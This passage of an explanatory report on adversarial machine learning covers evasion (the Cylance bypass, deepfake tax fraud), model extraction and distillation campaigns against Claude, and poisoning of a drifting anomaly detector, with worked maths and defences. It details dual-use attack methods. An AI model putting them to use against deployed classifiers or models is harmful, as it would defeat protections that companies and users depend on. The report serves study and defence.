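| Transfer from a proxy trained on the target's answers | Scores or verdicts | As many as the copy needs (4,000 in the hospital example), then few or none |

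Queries can also expose the attacker, since the company that runs the model can log them. A proxy model trained on public data avoids this, but the attacker may not find out whether an input works against the target until he uses it.

### What an attacker can really change

These methods work well on images because each pixel can go up or down a little and the result is still a picture. Words can't be changed by small amounts, so an attacker has to replace one word with another, and the sentence usually has to keep its meaning.

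Malware is even more awkward, because the gang edits a file and the company's software computes the features from it. Suppose that in the toy classifier *x*₁ counts functions the malware needs, *x*₃ depends on the program's structure, and *x*₂ counts pieces of text common in ordinary software. The gang can only raise *x*₂, and only by whole numbers. The smallest change that works is 1, which takes the score to −0.5. The unrestricted attack needed to change each feature by only a seventh as much.

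On the other hand, nobody inspects a program file for a bit of extra text, so the gang could raise *x*₂ by 50. An attacker who modifies malware is limited in the kind of change they can make, not in its size. A defender who protects a classifier against small changes to every feature may therefore be guarding against the wrong changes.

Researchers ran into this problem when they tried image methods on network traffic and phishing detectors. Vassilev and colleagues describe two groups whose methods produced inputs that could not exist, because features of real traffic depend on one another. But an attack that respects the constraints can be very simple. In another ATLAS exercise, the security company Palo Alto Networks tested a public model that identifies the web addresses through which criminals control hijacked computers. The model detected more than 70 per cent of addresses from each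 of 16 malware families. After the researchers inserted a single string into each address, it detected less than 25 per cent, according to MITRE.

With physical objects, the attacker doesn't control the final input at all. He may print a pattern on a pair of glasses frames, but the camera's distance, the angle and the light determine what the model receives. He therefore looks for a change δ that works on average over many simulated views. If *t* is a randomly chosen change of view and *y* is the correct label, he tries to

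maximise the average over *t* of *L*(*f*_θ(*t*(*x* + δ)), *y*).

A pattern that fools a model from many views generally has to be bolder than one made for a single digital picture. Attackers also have to confine it to something they can touch or wear. Researchers have fooled face recognition with printed glasses frames and a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers.

### Evasion as a sequence of ATLAS techniques

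Most evasion attacks follow some or all of these steps.

| Step | Tactic | Technique | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reconnaissance | Search Open Technical Databases (AML.T0000) | Reads papers or patents about the model |
| 2 | Resource Development | Acquire Public AI Artifacts (AML.T0002) | Collects similar data or models |
| 3 | AI Model Access | AI Model Inference API Access (AML.T0040), AI-Enabled Product or Service (AML.T0047), Physical Environment Access (AML.T0041) or Full AI Model Access (AML.T0044) | Finds a way to reach the model |
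| 4 | AI Attack Staging | Create Proxy AI Model (AML.T0005) | Builds or obtains a stand-in, if he needs one |
| 5 | AI Attack Staging | Craft Adversarial Data (AML.T0043) | Makes the changed input |
| 6 | AI Attack Staging | Verify Attack (AML.T0042) | Tries it on the proxy, or on the target with a few queries |
| 7 | Defense Evasion, Initial Access or Impact | Evade AI Model (AML.T0015) | Uses it |

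Step 5 has separate sub-techniques for white-box optimization, black-box optimization and black-box transfer. In another, called Manual Modification, the attacker uses knowledge of the model to edit an input by hand until something works. MITRE rates Manual Modification as realized and the three mathematical methods as only demonstrated. This difference is a first hint about whether real attackers use gradients.

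The tactic in step 7 depends on what the attacker gains. For example, making a translation service produce obscenities falls under the Impact tactic. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025) also matches evasion to the ATLAS technique now called Erode AI Model Integrity, in which an attacker keeps causing errors until people stop trusting the system.

### Researchers bypass the Cylance malware classifier

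In July 2019, two researchers at Skylight Cyber, a Sydney security company, published *Cylance, I Kill You!*, which described a way to get most malware past CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product that used a neural network. MITRE lists the case as an exercise, and Vassilev and colleagues say it did not lead to attacks by criminals.

The researchers started with Cylance's public talks and patent filings. They also had a copy of the product, and turned on detailed logging to see how it scored files. They discovered a second model, meant to let well-known legitimate programs through, whose favourable verdicts overrode the main model's. Without needing a proxy model or gradients, the researchers added features of such programs to malware by hand, and the second model then cleared the malware.

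The change was text added to the end of a file, which left the malware itself intact. This was equivalent to raising *x*₂ in the toy classifier. It was also close to a universal change, since the same text worked on many different files.

Sources disagree about how often the bypass worked. The researchers claimed success with all ten leading malware programs of May 2019 and close to 90 per cent of a larger sample of 384, according to TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*. *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a warning from CERT/CC, an American centre that tracks software flaws, puts the reported rate at about 85 per cent and says Cylance's own tests found 50 per cent. BlackBerry (2019), which owned Cylance, denied that the bypass was universal and said it defeated only one of the product's anti-malware components, in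 certain circumstances. MITRE still calls it universal. Even at the rate Cylance found, an attacker with two pieces of malware could expect to get one of them past the classifier.

Cylance released a patch on 21 July, three days after the researchers went public. The patch added checks for tampering, adjusted the model to detect when a few features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. CERT/CC expected it to stop the published strings but thought attackers could "almost certainly" still evade the model by manipulating the remaining features. It based this judgment on experience with image models, and acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files makes such attacks harder.

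MITRE dates the case to 7 September 2019, about seven weeks too late. That is the date of an update to the researchers' post.

### Criminals defeat a Chinese tax authority's face recognition

The fraud against the Shanghai tax office was a crime. Two people began it in 2018, and the authorities later caught and prosecuted them.

According to MITRE, the pair bought personal details and high-quality face photographs on an online black market and registered accounts in the victims' names. They used software to turn the photographs into videos in which the faces moved and blinked. They also bought modified phones that could present a video in place of the camera's live picture. The face recognition service accepted the videos, and the pair used the accounts to send invoices from a shell company.

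MITRE says the pair collected $77 million, but news reports suggest that this is a misreading. South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* gives $76.2 million as the value of the fake invoices, and ID Tech's *Fraudsters Use Deepfake Biometrics to Hack China's Taxation System* describes invoices worth as much as 500 million yuan, which is the same amount. Someone who issues a fake invoice doesn't necessarily receive its face value, so the pair may have made much less.

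It is debatable whether this was evasion in the mathematical sense. The videos showed the victims' faces, so the part of the system that compared faces may have worked correctly. The failure was in the check that a live person was in front of the camera. The pair did not need to find a small change to an input because they could replace the whole input. MITRE still classifies the case under Evade AI Model, which also covers deepfakes.

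The same doubt applies to a fraud against ID.me, an American identity-checking service. A man wore wigs in the photographs for fake driving licences and again in his selfies. The software correctly matched the pictures, since both showed him. He received at least $3.4 million in unemployment benefits, according to MITRE, and a court sentenced him to six years and nine months in prison for this and another fraud.

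Criminals still attack face recognition this way. In March 2026, police in Qingdao broke up a network that had made over 50,000 face videos for registering fake accounts, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Used for Large-Scale Identity Fraud in China* (2026). The entry's summary is AI-generated, and the figure needs checking. The Asia Business Daily's *Stole 10 Million Won with a Single Photo* reports that a court in Changsha jailed a man for a year and ten months after he used AI-generated faces and authentication codes to reset victims' payment passwords.

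### Defences and their limits

Defences against evasion have a poor record. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten methods of detecting adversarial examples, and in 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues defeated 13 more defences. Inventors had often tested their defences against weak attacks, or ones that ignored the defence. Researchers now expect new defences to be tested against adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the defence.

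In their 2025 taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues name adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification as the defenses that have held up best. They don't say how often each one stops an attack, and they consider building models that are both robust and accurate an unsolved problem.

**Adversarial training** teaches the model on attacked examples with their correct labels. Instead of minimising the ordinary loss, the developer looks for the θ that minimises

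(1/*n*) Σᵢ max_δ *L*(*f*_θ(*x*ᵢ + δ), *y*ᵢ),

where no feature of δ exceeds *e*. For each example, the training program first finds the most damaging change and then adjusts θ to cope with it. With *e* = 0.2, the worst version of the toy file scores 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2. Training would therefore treat the file as an error, although the classifier gets the original right.

If the program takes ten steps to find each change, it computes about eleven gradients for every one that ordinary training computes. The model also tends to become less accurate on ordinary inputs, because it can no longer rely as heavily on features that are informative but easy to manipulate. The training covers only the changes the developer thought of, so training against slight changes to every feature gives no assurance that the model will withstand a page of text added to the end of a file.

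A **certified bound** is a proven limit below which no change to the input can alter the verdict. For the toy file, that limit is the straight-line distance of 0.218. Neural networks are too complicated for this calculation, so randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of the input and takes the majority verdict. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a share *p* of the copies get that verdict, then for two classes no change shorter than σΦ⁻¹(*p*) can overturn it, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25, about 81 per cent of noisy copies of the toy file are classified as malicious, so no change shorter than about 0.22 can overturn the majority verdict.

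More noise can extend the guarantee, but it also blurs the input and makes the model less accurate. Some inputs get no guarantee at all. The guarantee is worthless in the malware example because the gang can raise *x*₂ by 1 or by 50, far beyond 0.22, and still have a working program. Formal verification, which proves the same sort of result by working through the network's arithmetic, has the same weakness and takes a great deal of computation for large networks.

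**Input checks** try to reject suspicious inputs before or after the model sees them. Vassilev and colleagues cite research finding that detecting adversarial examples in general is as hard as making a model that resists them. More specific checks may be more useful. A tax office could try to confirm that a video comes from a real camera, regardless of whose face it shows. An antivirus company could ignore text that the program never uses, though it would also lose some evidence about honest files.

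**Limits on queries** slow attacks from outside. With a cap of 100 queries a day per account, an attack that needs 1,000 would take ten days, unless the attacker opened ten accounts. A company can also return verdicts without scores, which gives the attacker less information. Neither measure prevents an attacker from using a proxy trained on public data, and MITRE points out that an attacker who only wants to check a finished input needs very few queries.

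After the Cylance case, CERT/CC advised developers to keep using signatures and fixed rules alongside machine learning, and customers to have a mail server, web proxy or network monitor check files as well. An input that fools one model then still has to get past tools that work differently.

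## Extraction: copying a model or recovering its data through queries

The gang in the hospital example copied the malware classifier only to get a program past it. Other attackers want the copy itself, because it saves them the cost of developing a model, or they want the training data or information about it. A copy may reproduce the original's exact parameters θ or only its behavior. An intruder on the company's servers could take the model file, but extraction requires only the ability to query the model and read its answers.

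### Exact parameters from scores

Take a model with two features, *x* and *y*, that returns the score

*f*(*x*, *y*) = 3*x* − 2*y* + 1.

The attacker knows that the model has the form *ax* + *by* + *c* but doesn't know the three numbers. Three queries are enough to find them.

| Query | Score | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | *c* = 1 |
| (1, 0) | 4 | *a* = 4 − 1 = 3 |
| (0, 1) | −1 | *b* = −1 − 1 = −2 |

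A linear model with *d* features has *d* weights and a constant, so there are *d* + 1 unknowns. Each score gives the attacker one equation, so he needs *d* + 1 well-chosen queries. If he had asked about (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0), he would still know nothing about *b*.

Many classifiers convert the score *s* into a probability, *p* = 1/(1 + e^−*s*). This hardly slows the attacker, who can reverse the formula with *s* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Rounding slows him a little more. If the service rounds probabilities to two decimal places, the first two queries return 0.73 and 0.98, and the attacker calculates *a* as 2.90 instead of 3. He can improve the estimate with more queries.

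### When the service returns only a label

Suppose the service returns "positive" if the score is above zero and "negative" otherwise. The same three queries now produce positive, positive and negative, which is consistent with a huge number of models.

The attacker can instead look for the boundary with the same halving search that an evasion attacker uses. Ten queries between (0, 0) and (0, 1) show that the label changes at *y* = 0.5, to within about a thousandth. A similar search between (0, 0) and (−1, 0) finds a change at *x* = −1/3. The only straight line through both points is 3*x* − 2*y* + 1 = 0. The two searches take 23 queries, including three to check their endpoints.

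He still doesn't have the exact parameters. The model 6*x* − 4*y* + 2 has the same boundary and gives the same labels, so he can't tell the two apart however many queries he makes. With *d* features, he needs *d* points on the boundary. For 100 features, he needs about 1,100 queries instead of 101, if each search crosses the boundary.

Hiding the scores therefore meant the attack needed about eleven times as many queries, and it kept the magnitude of the weights secret. But the copy still matches the original's verdict except on inputs very close to the boundary, which is all many attackers want.

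Neural networks are harder to recover exactly. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers have extracted small networks built from units that output zero for any negative input. They estimated gradients from queries, much as an evasion attacker does. These methods don't work on commercial language models, which are far larger, contain other kinds of components and return answers of limited precision. Commercial models also take words as input, and an attacker can't make the tiny changes to words that this kind of gradient estimation requires.

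### Copies that learn from the answers

An attacker who can't calculate the parameters can train a new model on the target's answers. *Protecting Intellectual Property of Language Generation APIs with Lexical Watermark* (2021) describes the usual procedure. The attacker gathers inputs from public data, sends them to the service, and pairs each input with the answer. Writing *g*_φ for the copy and φ for its parameters, he then looks for the φ that minimises

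(1/*n*) Σᵢ *L*(*g*_φ(*x*ᵢ), *f*_θ(*x*ᵢ)).

This is ordinary training, except that the target's answer *f*_θ(*x*ᵢ) replaces the true label *y*ᵢ, so the attacker doesn't need analysts to label his files. He can then use the copy without paying the service's charges, or sell access to the copy for less than the service does.

Carlini and colleagues distinguish two ways a copy can succeed. It has *accuracy* if it does as well as the target on some set of tasks, and *fidelity* if it gives nearly the same output as the target on every valid input. Suppose the malware classifier judges 900 of 1,000 test files correctly. One copy also gets 900 right, but its 100 errors fall on different files, so it agrees with the target on only 800. Another copy repeats all the target's errors and makes 20 more, so it gets 880 right and agrees with the target on 980.

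A company that wants to sell a product should choose the copy with 900 correct answers. An attacker preparing an evasion attack would usually do better with the copy that gives the same answer as the target on 980 files, since he wants to know where the target goes wrong. But 1,000 ordinary files can't establish fidelity in Carlini and colleagues' sense, because the two models might classify the strange files an attacker would make differently.

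Learned copies can be cheap. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) reports on copying commercial embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers used to find texts with similar meanings. The researchers estimated that collecting the answers they needed cost $88 for OpenAI's model and $68 for Cohere's, and that stealing a model this way cost less than $300. Cohere's model was easier to copy, probably because the researchers could start from a public model of the same family. Cohere had also published its model's answers for two large collections of text, which an attacker could use for training without sending any queries.

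### How researchers recovered one layer of a commercial model

Carlini and colleagues were the first to extract precise parameters from a commercial language model, though they recovered only the last layer. The models are no longer in use and the providers have changed their services, but the mathematics is still a good example of what a model's answers can reveal.

A language model converts a prompt into a list of *h* numbers, called the hidden state. Its last layer multiplies the hidden state by a matrix **W** to produce one score for each token (a word or part of a word) in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than *h*. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, while the hidden states of the openly published LLaMA models have between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers.

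A toy model with *h* = 2 and a vocabulary of four words might turn a hidden state (*a*, *b*) into the scores (*a*, *b*, *a* + *b*, *a* − *b*). One prompt might produce (1, 0, 1, 1) and another (0, 1, 1, −1). A third produces (2, 3, 5, −1), which is twice the first list plus three times the second. Every other list the attacker collects will also be a mixture of the first two, so he can conclude that *h* is 2 without seeing a hidden state.

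Carlini and colleagues did the same with thousands of prompts and counted how many lists they could collect before new ones added no information. The lists also gave them **W**, but only up to an unknown *h* × *h* matrix, because scrambling the hidden states and unscrambling them in the last layer gives identical answers, just as 3*x* − 2*y* + 1 and 6*x* − 4*y* + 2 give identical labels.

No commercial service returned the full list of scores, but some returned probabilities for the few most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the chance of particular tokens. The researchers combined these two features to reconstruct the full list a few tokens at a time.

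| OpenAI model | Hidden state | Queries and cost to find its size | Queries and cost to find the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | Under 2 million, $1 | Under 20 million, $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | Under 4 million, $2 | Under 40 million, $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | Under 40 million, $200 | Under 400 million, $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | Under 40 million, $800 | Under 400 million, $8,000 (estimate) |

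OpenAI gave permission for the work and confirmed that the sizes were correct. It asked the researchers not to publish the sizes of the two gpt-3.5 models, and they did not try to extract those models' last layers.

Hiding the probabilities would have increased the number of queries needed but not stopped the attack. The best method needed one query for every four scores when the top five probabilities were visible, compared with 3.7 queries per score, nearly fifteen times as many, when none were. The result was also less precise without the probabilities.

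Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract layers beyond the last one, and no immediate practical consequences of knowing that layer. They left open whether exact extraction was more dangerous than copying a model's behaviour. The extraction campaigns that companies have complained about since then have all aimed to copy behaviour.

### Recovering the training data

Queries can also reveal information about a model's training data. Kiribuchi and colleagues distinguish six types of attack that do this. In membership inference, the attacker has a person's record and tries to determine whether it was in the training data. In data extraction, the attacker tries to get the model to reproduce the training data. The other four include attribute inference, which fills in a missing detail of one person's record, and property inference, which infers a fact about the whole dataset, such as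 how many of the patients in it smoke. Kiribuchi and colleagues found no entry in ATLAS for attribute or property inference.

Membership inference is possible because a model usually fits its training examples better than new ones. In a hypothetical case, a clinic trains a model on the records of 100 patients with a particular disease. An attacker has records of 10,000 people in the town, including those 100, and queries the model about each person. The model's confidence is above 0.99 for 60 of the 100 patients and for one in five of the other 9,900 people.

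If the attacker tests his method on 100 patients and 100 other people, he is right 70 per cent of the time. In the town, the same method picks out 2,040 people, of whom only 60 are patients. High accuracy on a balanced test can therefore exaggerate the danger to a typical person. It can also hide a danger to a few people. If a stricter threshold picks out ten patients and ten others, the attacker has a 50 per cent chance of being right about each one, and he has come close to learning the diagnosis of those ten patients.

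A language model that has seen a passage many times in training may memorize it word for word and complete it when given the beginning. An attacker can use this to extract training data, but has to distinguish memorized text from invented text. If a model completes a ten-digit account number correctly, the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence, because a random guess would succeed once in ten billion attempts. But an outsider who doesn't already know the number can't check it, and may have to rely on indirect evidence, such as the model repeatedly giving the same unlikely answer.

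A developer can remove duplicates from the data, or add noise during training so that no single record has much influence on the parameters θ. The second method, called differential privacy, mathematically guarantees a limit on that influence, but the noise tends to make the model less accurate. Differential privacy also doesn't prevent anyone from copying the model's general behaviour, which a competitor would want to do.

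### The distillation campaigns against Claude

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers often distil their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. They can also distil a competitor's model if they can collect enough of its answers. A language model's answer contains far more than a label, since it may include a working program or every step of a solution.

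In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying abilities from its language model Claude on an "industrial" scale.

| Company | Exchanges attributed to it | What it was after | Grounds for the attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and replies to political questions that would satisfy censors | Metadata (technical details sent with each request) traced to particular researchers |
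| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by AI agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by AI agents | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its published product plans |

MiniMax accounts for about four-fifths of the exchanges, and DeepSeek, the best-known of the three, for less than 1 per cent. The number of exchanges doesn't measure harm. DeepSeek, for example, had Claude grade answers, and another model can learn from those grades repeatedly.

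Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It said the companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, many through businesses that resell access. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, replaced any that Anthropic closed, and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. The accounts averaged around 700 exchanges each. The campaigns lasted weeks to months, according to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, so many accounts might not have looked unusually busy.

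The companies also adapted their campaigns. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Moonshot moved from a broad range of tasks to a narrower effort to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. These changes make "campaign" a better word than "technique". The ATLAS technique Extract AI Model describes the exchanges, but it doesn't cover buying access, replacing lost accounts or choosing a new target.

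This is Anthropic's own account. The post contains no logs that an outsider could check, and Anthropic does not explain how it separated distillation from other customers' requests in the same accounts. Anthropic also had reasons to publicise the matter, because it competes with the three companies and supports limits on chip exports to China, which it argues for in the post. It said that it had "high confidence" in each attribution and that industry partners had seen the same actors in some cases. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told Fox News that the Chinese companies' gains were "substantial" but that Anthropic could not quantify them precisely. The evidence that somebody collected answers on a large scale is therefore stronger than the evidence of how much it helped them.

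OpenAI and Google made the same complaint that month. In a letter to a US House committee, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American companies' work. It added that Chinese developers had moved beyond extracting models' written reasoning to longer processes that combined data generation, cleaning and further training. According to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Google also reported coordinated campaigns by Chinese companies. Three complaints are stronger evidence than one, but all three companies sell models that compete with the Chinese ones.

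### Larger campaigns later in 2026

In June, Anthropic accused people affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba of conducting 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, through more than 25,000 accounts. By September, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), Anthropic had attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, about nine times as many as in the three campaigns it reported in February. The periods overlap, so the two figures for Alibaba shouldn't be added together.

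The September accusations covered seven companies.

| Company | Exchanges attributed to it | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | June to July |

Anthropic also named Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax. At its peak, Alibaba's operation made almost three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. A person typing questions could not keep up that rate, so these accounts should have been easier to spot than those in February.

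According to Infobae, Anthropic said that Moonshot secretly forwarded about 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days and passed off the answers as the work of its own model, Kimi. The customers did not know their questions were going to an American company. Zhipu reportedly tried to extract cybersecurity abilities from Anthropic's most advanced model, Fable, found its defences too difficult to get past, and turned to the older Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says its cases are the most notable ones, not typical misuse, so the totals can't show how common distillation is. Some of the increase since February may also come from better detection.

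### The replies, and whether "attack" is the right word

The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not answered Fox News by the time it published its story in February. Alibaba did not immediately respond to the September accusations, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

Chinese officials have said more. TechRadar reports that the Chinese embassy in Washington denied earlier accusations and said Beijing takes protecting intellectual property seriously. In September the commerce ministry denied the allegations and said the United States had itself "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*.

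*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, quotes Tian Feng, who calls distillation a widely adopted industry method and the accusations an attempt to hold China back. Tian is hardly neutral, since he used to head a research institute at SenseTime, one of the companies Anthropic accused three months later. Still, he is right that distillation is common, and Anthropic agrees. Computer Weekly raises a different objection, that many people have accused the American developers of training on other people's data without permission.

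Others do describe distillation in security terms. In testimony to the House committee, Yusuf Mahmood listed it among the "attack vectors" that Chinese companies use to steal American AI. *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) treats distillation attacks as another name for model extraction attacks, which would put them in both the NIST taxonomy and ATLAS.

The disagreement is partly about two separate acts. One is training a model on a competitor's answers, which may break a contract but involves no deception if the customer uses their own name and pays the bill. The other is opening thousands of accounts under false identities to get around a ban. "Attack" is a reasonable word for the second, if Anthropic's account is accurate. Calling the first an attack doesn't settle the legal question of whether it is theft.

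Some news reports have added to the confusion. Fortune (2026) wrote that Anthropic had alleged violations of "corporate law", but Anthropic's post mentions only its terms of service and regional restrictions. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) describes foreign entities as "cracking into" American networks, although distillation requires no break-in.

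### What the US government did

On 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused actors, mostly Chinese, of industrial-scale campaigns to copy American AI. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he warned copying could also remove a model's safeguards. According to the Washington Examiner, he conceded that the copies did not match the originals' full capabilities. The State Department told its diplomats to raise the subject with other governments. Uren doubted that any of this would worry the Chinese companies.

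The most detailed official document, published in September, is NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It says that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun have extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' strategy. They also dispute DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million, arguing that it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

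Five of the six companies were also on Anthropic's September list. This overlap gives Anthropic some support, but it may not be independent evidence, because Anthropic had said in February that it was sharing technical evidence with the authorities.

The agencies matched the companies' behaviour to ten ATLAS tactics, from Resource Development to Impact, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). The article also lists methods that the agencies say ATLAS doesn't cover, including the grey market in resold access. But MITRE had added a record for that, AI Service Proxies, on 30 March, so the agencies may have worked from an older version. Their other examples, such as pooling premium accounts and automatically switching between providers, seem more likely to be real gaps.

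### Defences and what they cost other customers

The policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told a Senate committee in April that AI companies have to balance preventing misuse against making their products easy to use. Every defence against extraction involves a version of this trade-off, because the attacker asks for the same thing as a paying customer.

As with evasion, attackers can get around query limits by using many accounts. At a limit of 100 queries a day, one account would need nearly 550 years to make the 20 million queries that Carlini and colleagues allowed for extracting ada's last layer, but 20,000 accounts would need only ten days. A limit that low would also make the service useless to a business that processes thousands of documents a day. To enforce a limit across false identities, a provider would have to pool and compare the queries of all its customers, which Carlini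 and colleagues consider a significant risk to privacy.

Less detailed outputs are the natural defence against exact extraction. OpenAI and Google both changed their services after Carlini and colleagues told them of the attack. The simplest change would be to stop customers from adjusting the chance of particular tokens, but some use that feature to keep a model's answers within a fixed format. A provider could instead let each query adjust those chances or return probabilities, but not both, which would make the attack about ten times as expensive. Adding noise to the scores can stop the attack but may make the model less useful.

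These measures do little against distillation, because the attacker wants the same text that the customer pays for. A provider can shorten or hide the model's written reasoning, which makes the answers less valuable for training but also removes steps that an accountant might use to check a calculation.

Defenders can compare accounts to find patterns that no single account reveals. The agencies suggest watching for round-the-clock use, new subscriptions that reach their limit almost at once, and groups of accounts that behave alike. Anthropic looks for similar patterns and has tightened identity checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which fraudsters had exploited most. Honest students and small companies must therefore provide more proof of identity too. A firm that runs automated jobs overnight may also look suspicious. Carlini and colleagues warn that attackers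 can often get around this kind of detection.

A provider's response to suspected extraction matters as much as detecting it. The agencies recommend that providers move suspected operators to a weaker model without telling them, and secretly alter the answers in confirmed cases. This could spoil the attacker's training data. But a customer suspected by mistake would pay for one model and receive a weaker one without knowing to complain. The agencies report that Chinese companies already test the quality of answers to detect such countermeasures, so attackers may notice the switch before honest customers do.

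Watermarking may help a provider prove that its model was copied, though it doesn't prevent copying. In a lexical watermark, the provider makes its model favour certain words over their synonyms, and a copy trained on the model's answers learns to favour them too. Suppose an ordinary model uses each of two synonyms half the time. If a suspect model uses the marked word 60 times out of 100, that is weak evidence of copying, because chance alone would produce at least 60 about 3 per cent of the time. If it uses the marked word 600 times out of 1,000, the evidence is much stronger, because chance alone would produce at least 600 less than once in a billion trials.

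Even then, the owner of the suspect model might have an innocent explanation. A developer who trains on public web pages could pick up the watermark from AI-written text that people have published there, without querying the original model. The provider still has to persuade a court or a government to act on the evidence. Watermarking also makes the wording slightly less natural for legitimate customers.

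## Poisoning and backdoors: changing what a model learns

Evasion and extraction leave a model as the attacker found it, but poisoning changes its parameters θ.

### One optimisation inside another

Suppose a developer has some honest examples and an attacker slips in a set *P* of his own. The developer trains on both without knowing which is which, and ends up with

θ(*P*) = the θ that minimises Σ_honest *L*(*f*_θ(*x*), *y*) + Σ_*P* *L*(*f*_θ(*x*), *y*).

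The attacker wants to choose *P* so as to

maximise *G*(θ(*P*)), with *P* in *B*.

*G* measures what the attacker gains from the trained model, such as the chance that it classifies his malware as safe. *B* stands for the sets of examples he could get into the training data.

Researchers call this a bilevel problem because the attacker's optimisation contains the developer's. This makes poisoning harder to plan than evasion. An evasion attacker works on a fixed model and can test a change almost at once, but a poisoner has to retrain the whole model to measure exactly how one more example affects it.

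Many attackers therefore take shortcuts. The 2022 survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* sorts published attacks by whether they tackle the bilevel problem or do something simpler, such as flipping labels. It also separates attacks on models trained from scratch from attacks on fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on new data. According to Vassilev and colleagues, attackers with partial knowledge who want to ruin a model mostly prepare their examples on a proxy model and hope they transfer to the target.

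### A detector that drifts

Both optimisations are easy to do by hand for a very simple anomaly detector. The operator trains it on 100 measurements, all equal to 0. Training sets the centre θ to their mean, which minimises the sum of squared distances (*x* − θ)². The detector then accepts any measurement within 2 of the centre.

The attacker wants it to accept a measurement of 2.3. The operator retrains only on measurements that the detector has accepted, so the attacker can't use anything above 2. His best choice is 2 itself. He submits 25 such points, and the new centre is

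(100 × 0 + 25 × 2)/125 = 0.4.

The detector now accepts everything from −1.6 to 2.4, including his 2.3. It also rejects an honest measurement of −1.8, which it would have accepted before.

He can't get much further with a single retraining. Even with a million points at 2, the centre would stay below 2 and the upper limit below 4. But after each retraining he can submit 25 more points at the new limit. How far he gets depends on what other data the operator trains on.

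| Upper limit after | All past data, nothing new from honest sources | 100 past points picked at random | 100 new honest points each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 2.40 | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| 2 rounds | 2.73 | 2.80 | 2.48 |
| 3 rounds | 3.02 | 3.20 | 2.50 |
| 5 rounds | 3.49 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| 8 rounds | 4.04 | 5.20 | 2.50 |

Keeping all the old data slows the drift, because each batch of 25 is a smaller share of the total, but doesn't stop it. New honest data can stop it. If the attacker supplies a share *p* of each round's data, the centre settles at 2*p*/(1 − *p*), which is 0.5 when *p* is one fifth. If the attacker supplies more than half, the centre moves past 2, the detector starts rejecting the honest points, and the drift continues without limit.

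The operator could also use the median instead of the mean. The median stays at 0 as long as the attacker's points are a minority. If the operator keeps all the old data and collects nothing new, the attacker's points become the majority in the fifth round and the upper limit jumps to 4, which is worse than with the mean. A third option is to compare each new version with a trusted set of old measurements and reject any version whose centre has moved by more than 0.1. This would stop the attack in the first round, but it would also prevent the detector from adapting to real changes, which is usually the reason for retraining it.

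Vassilev and colleagues describe the same difficulty in industrial plants, where operators retrain attack detectors as normal readings shift. An attacker can imitate a faulty sensor during retraining so that the detector later ignores a real attack. An enemy might do something similar through a battlefield sensor.

### What a poisoner wants from the model

**Availability poisoning** makes a model worse for everyone. In 2008, attackers on spam filters wrote spam that contained long runs of words from legitimate emails. The filters learned to associate those words with spam and began blocking legitimate mail. Flipping labels is the simplest method, but the attacker may have to flip them on a large share of the data, and the operator will usually notice the drop in accuracy.

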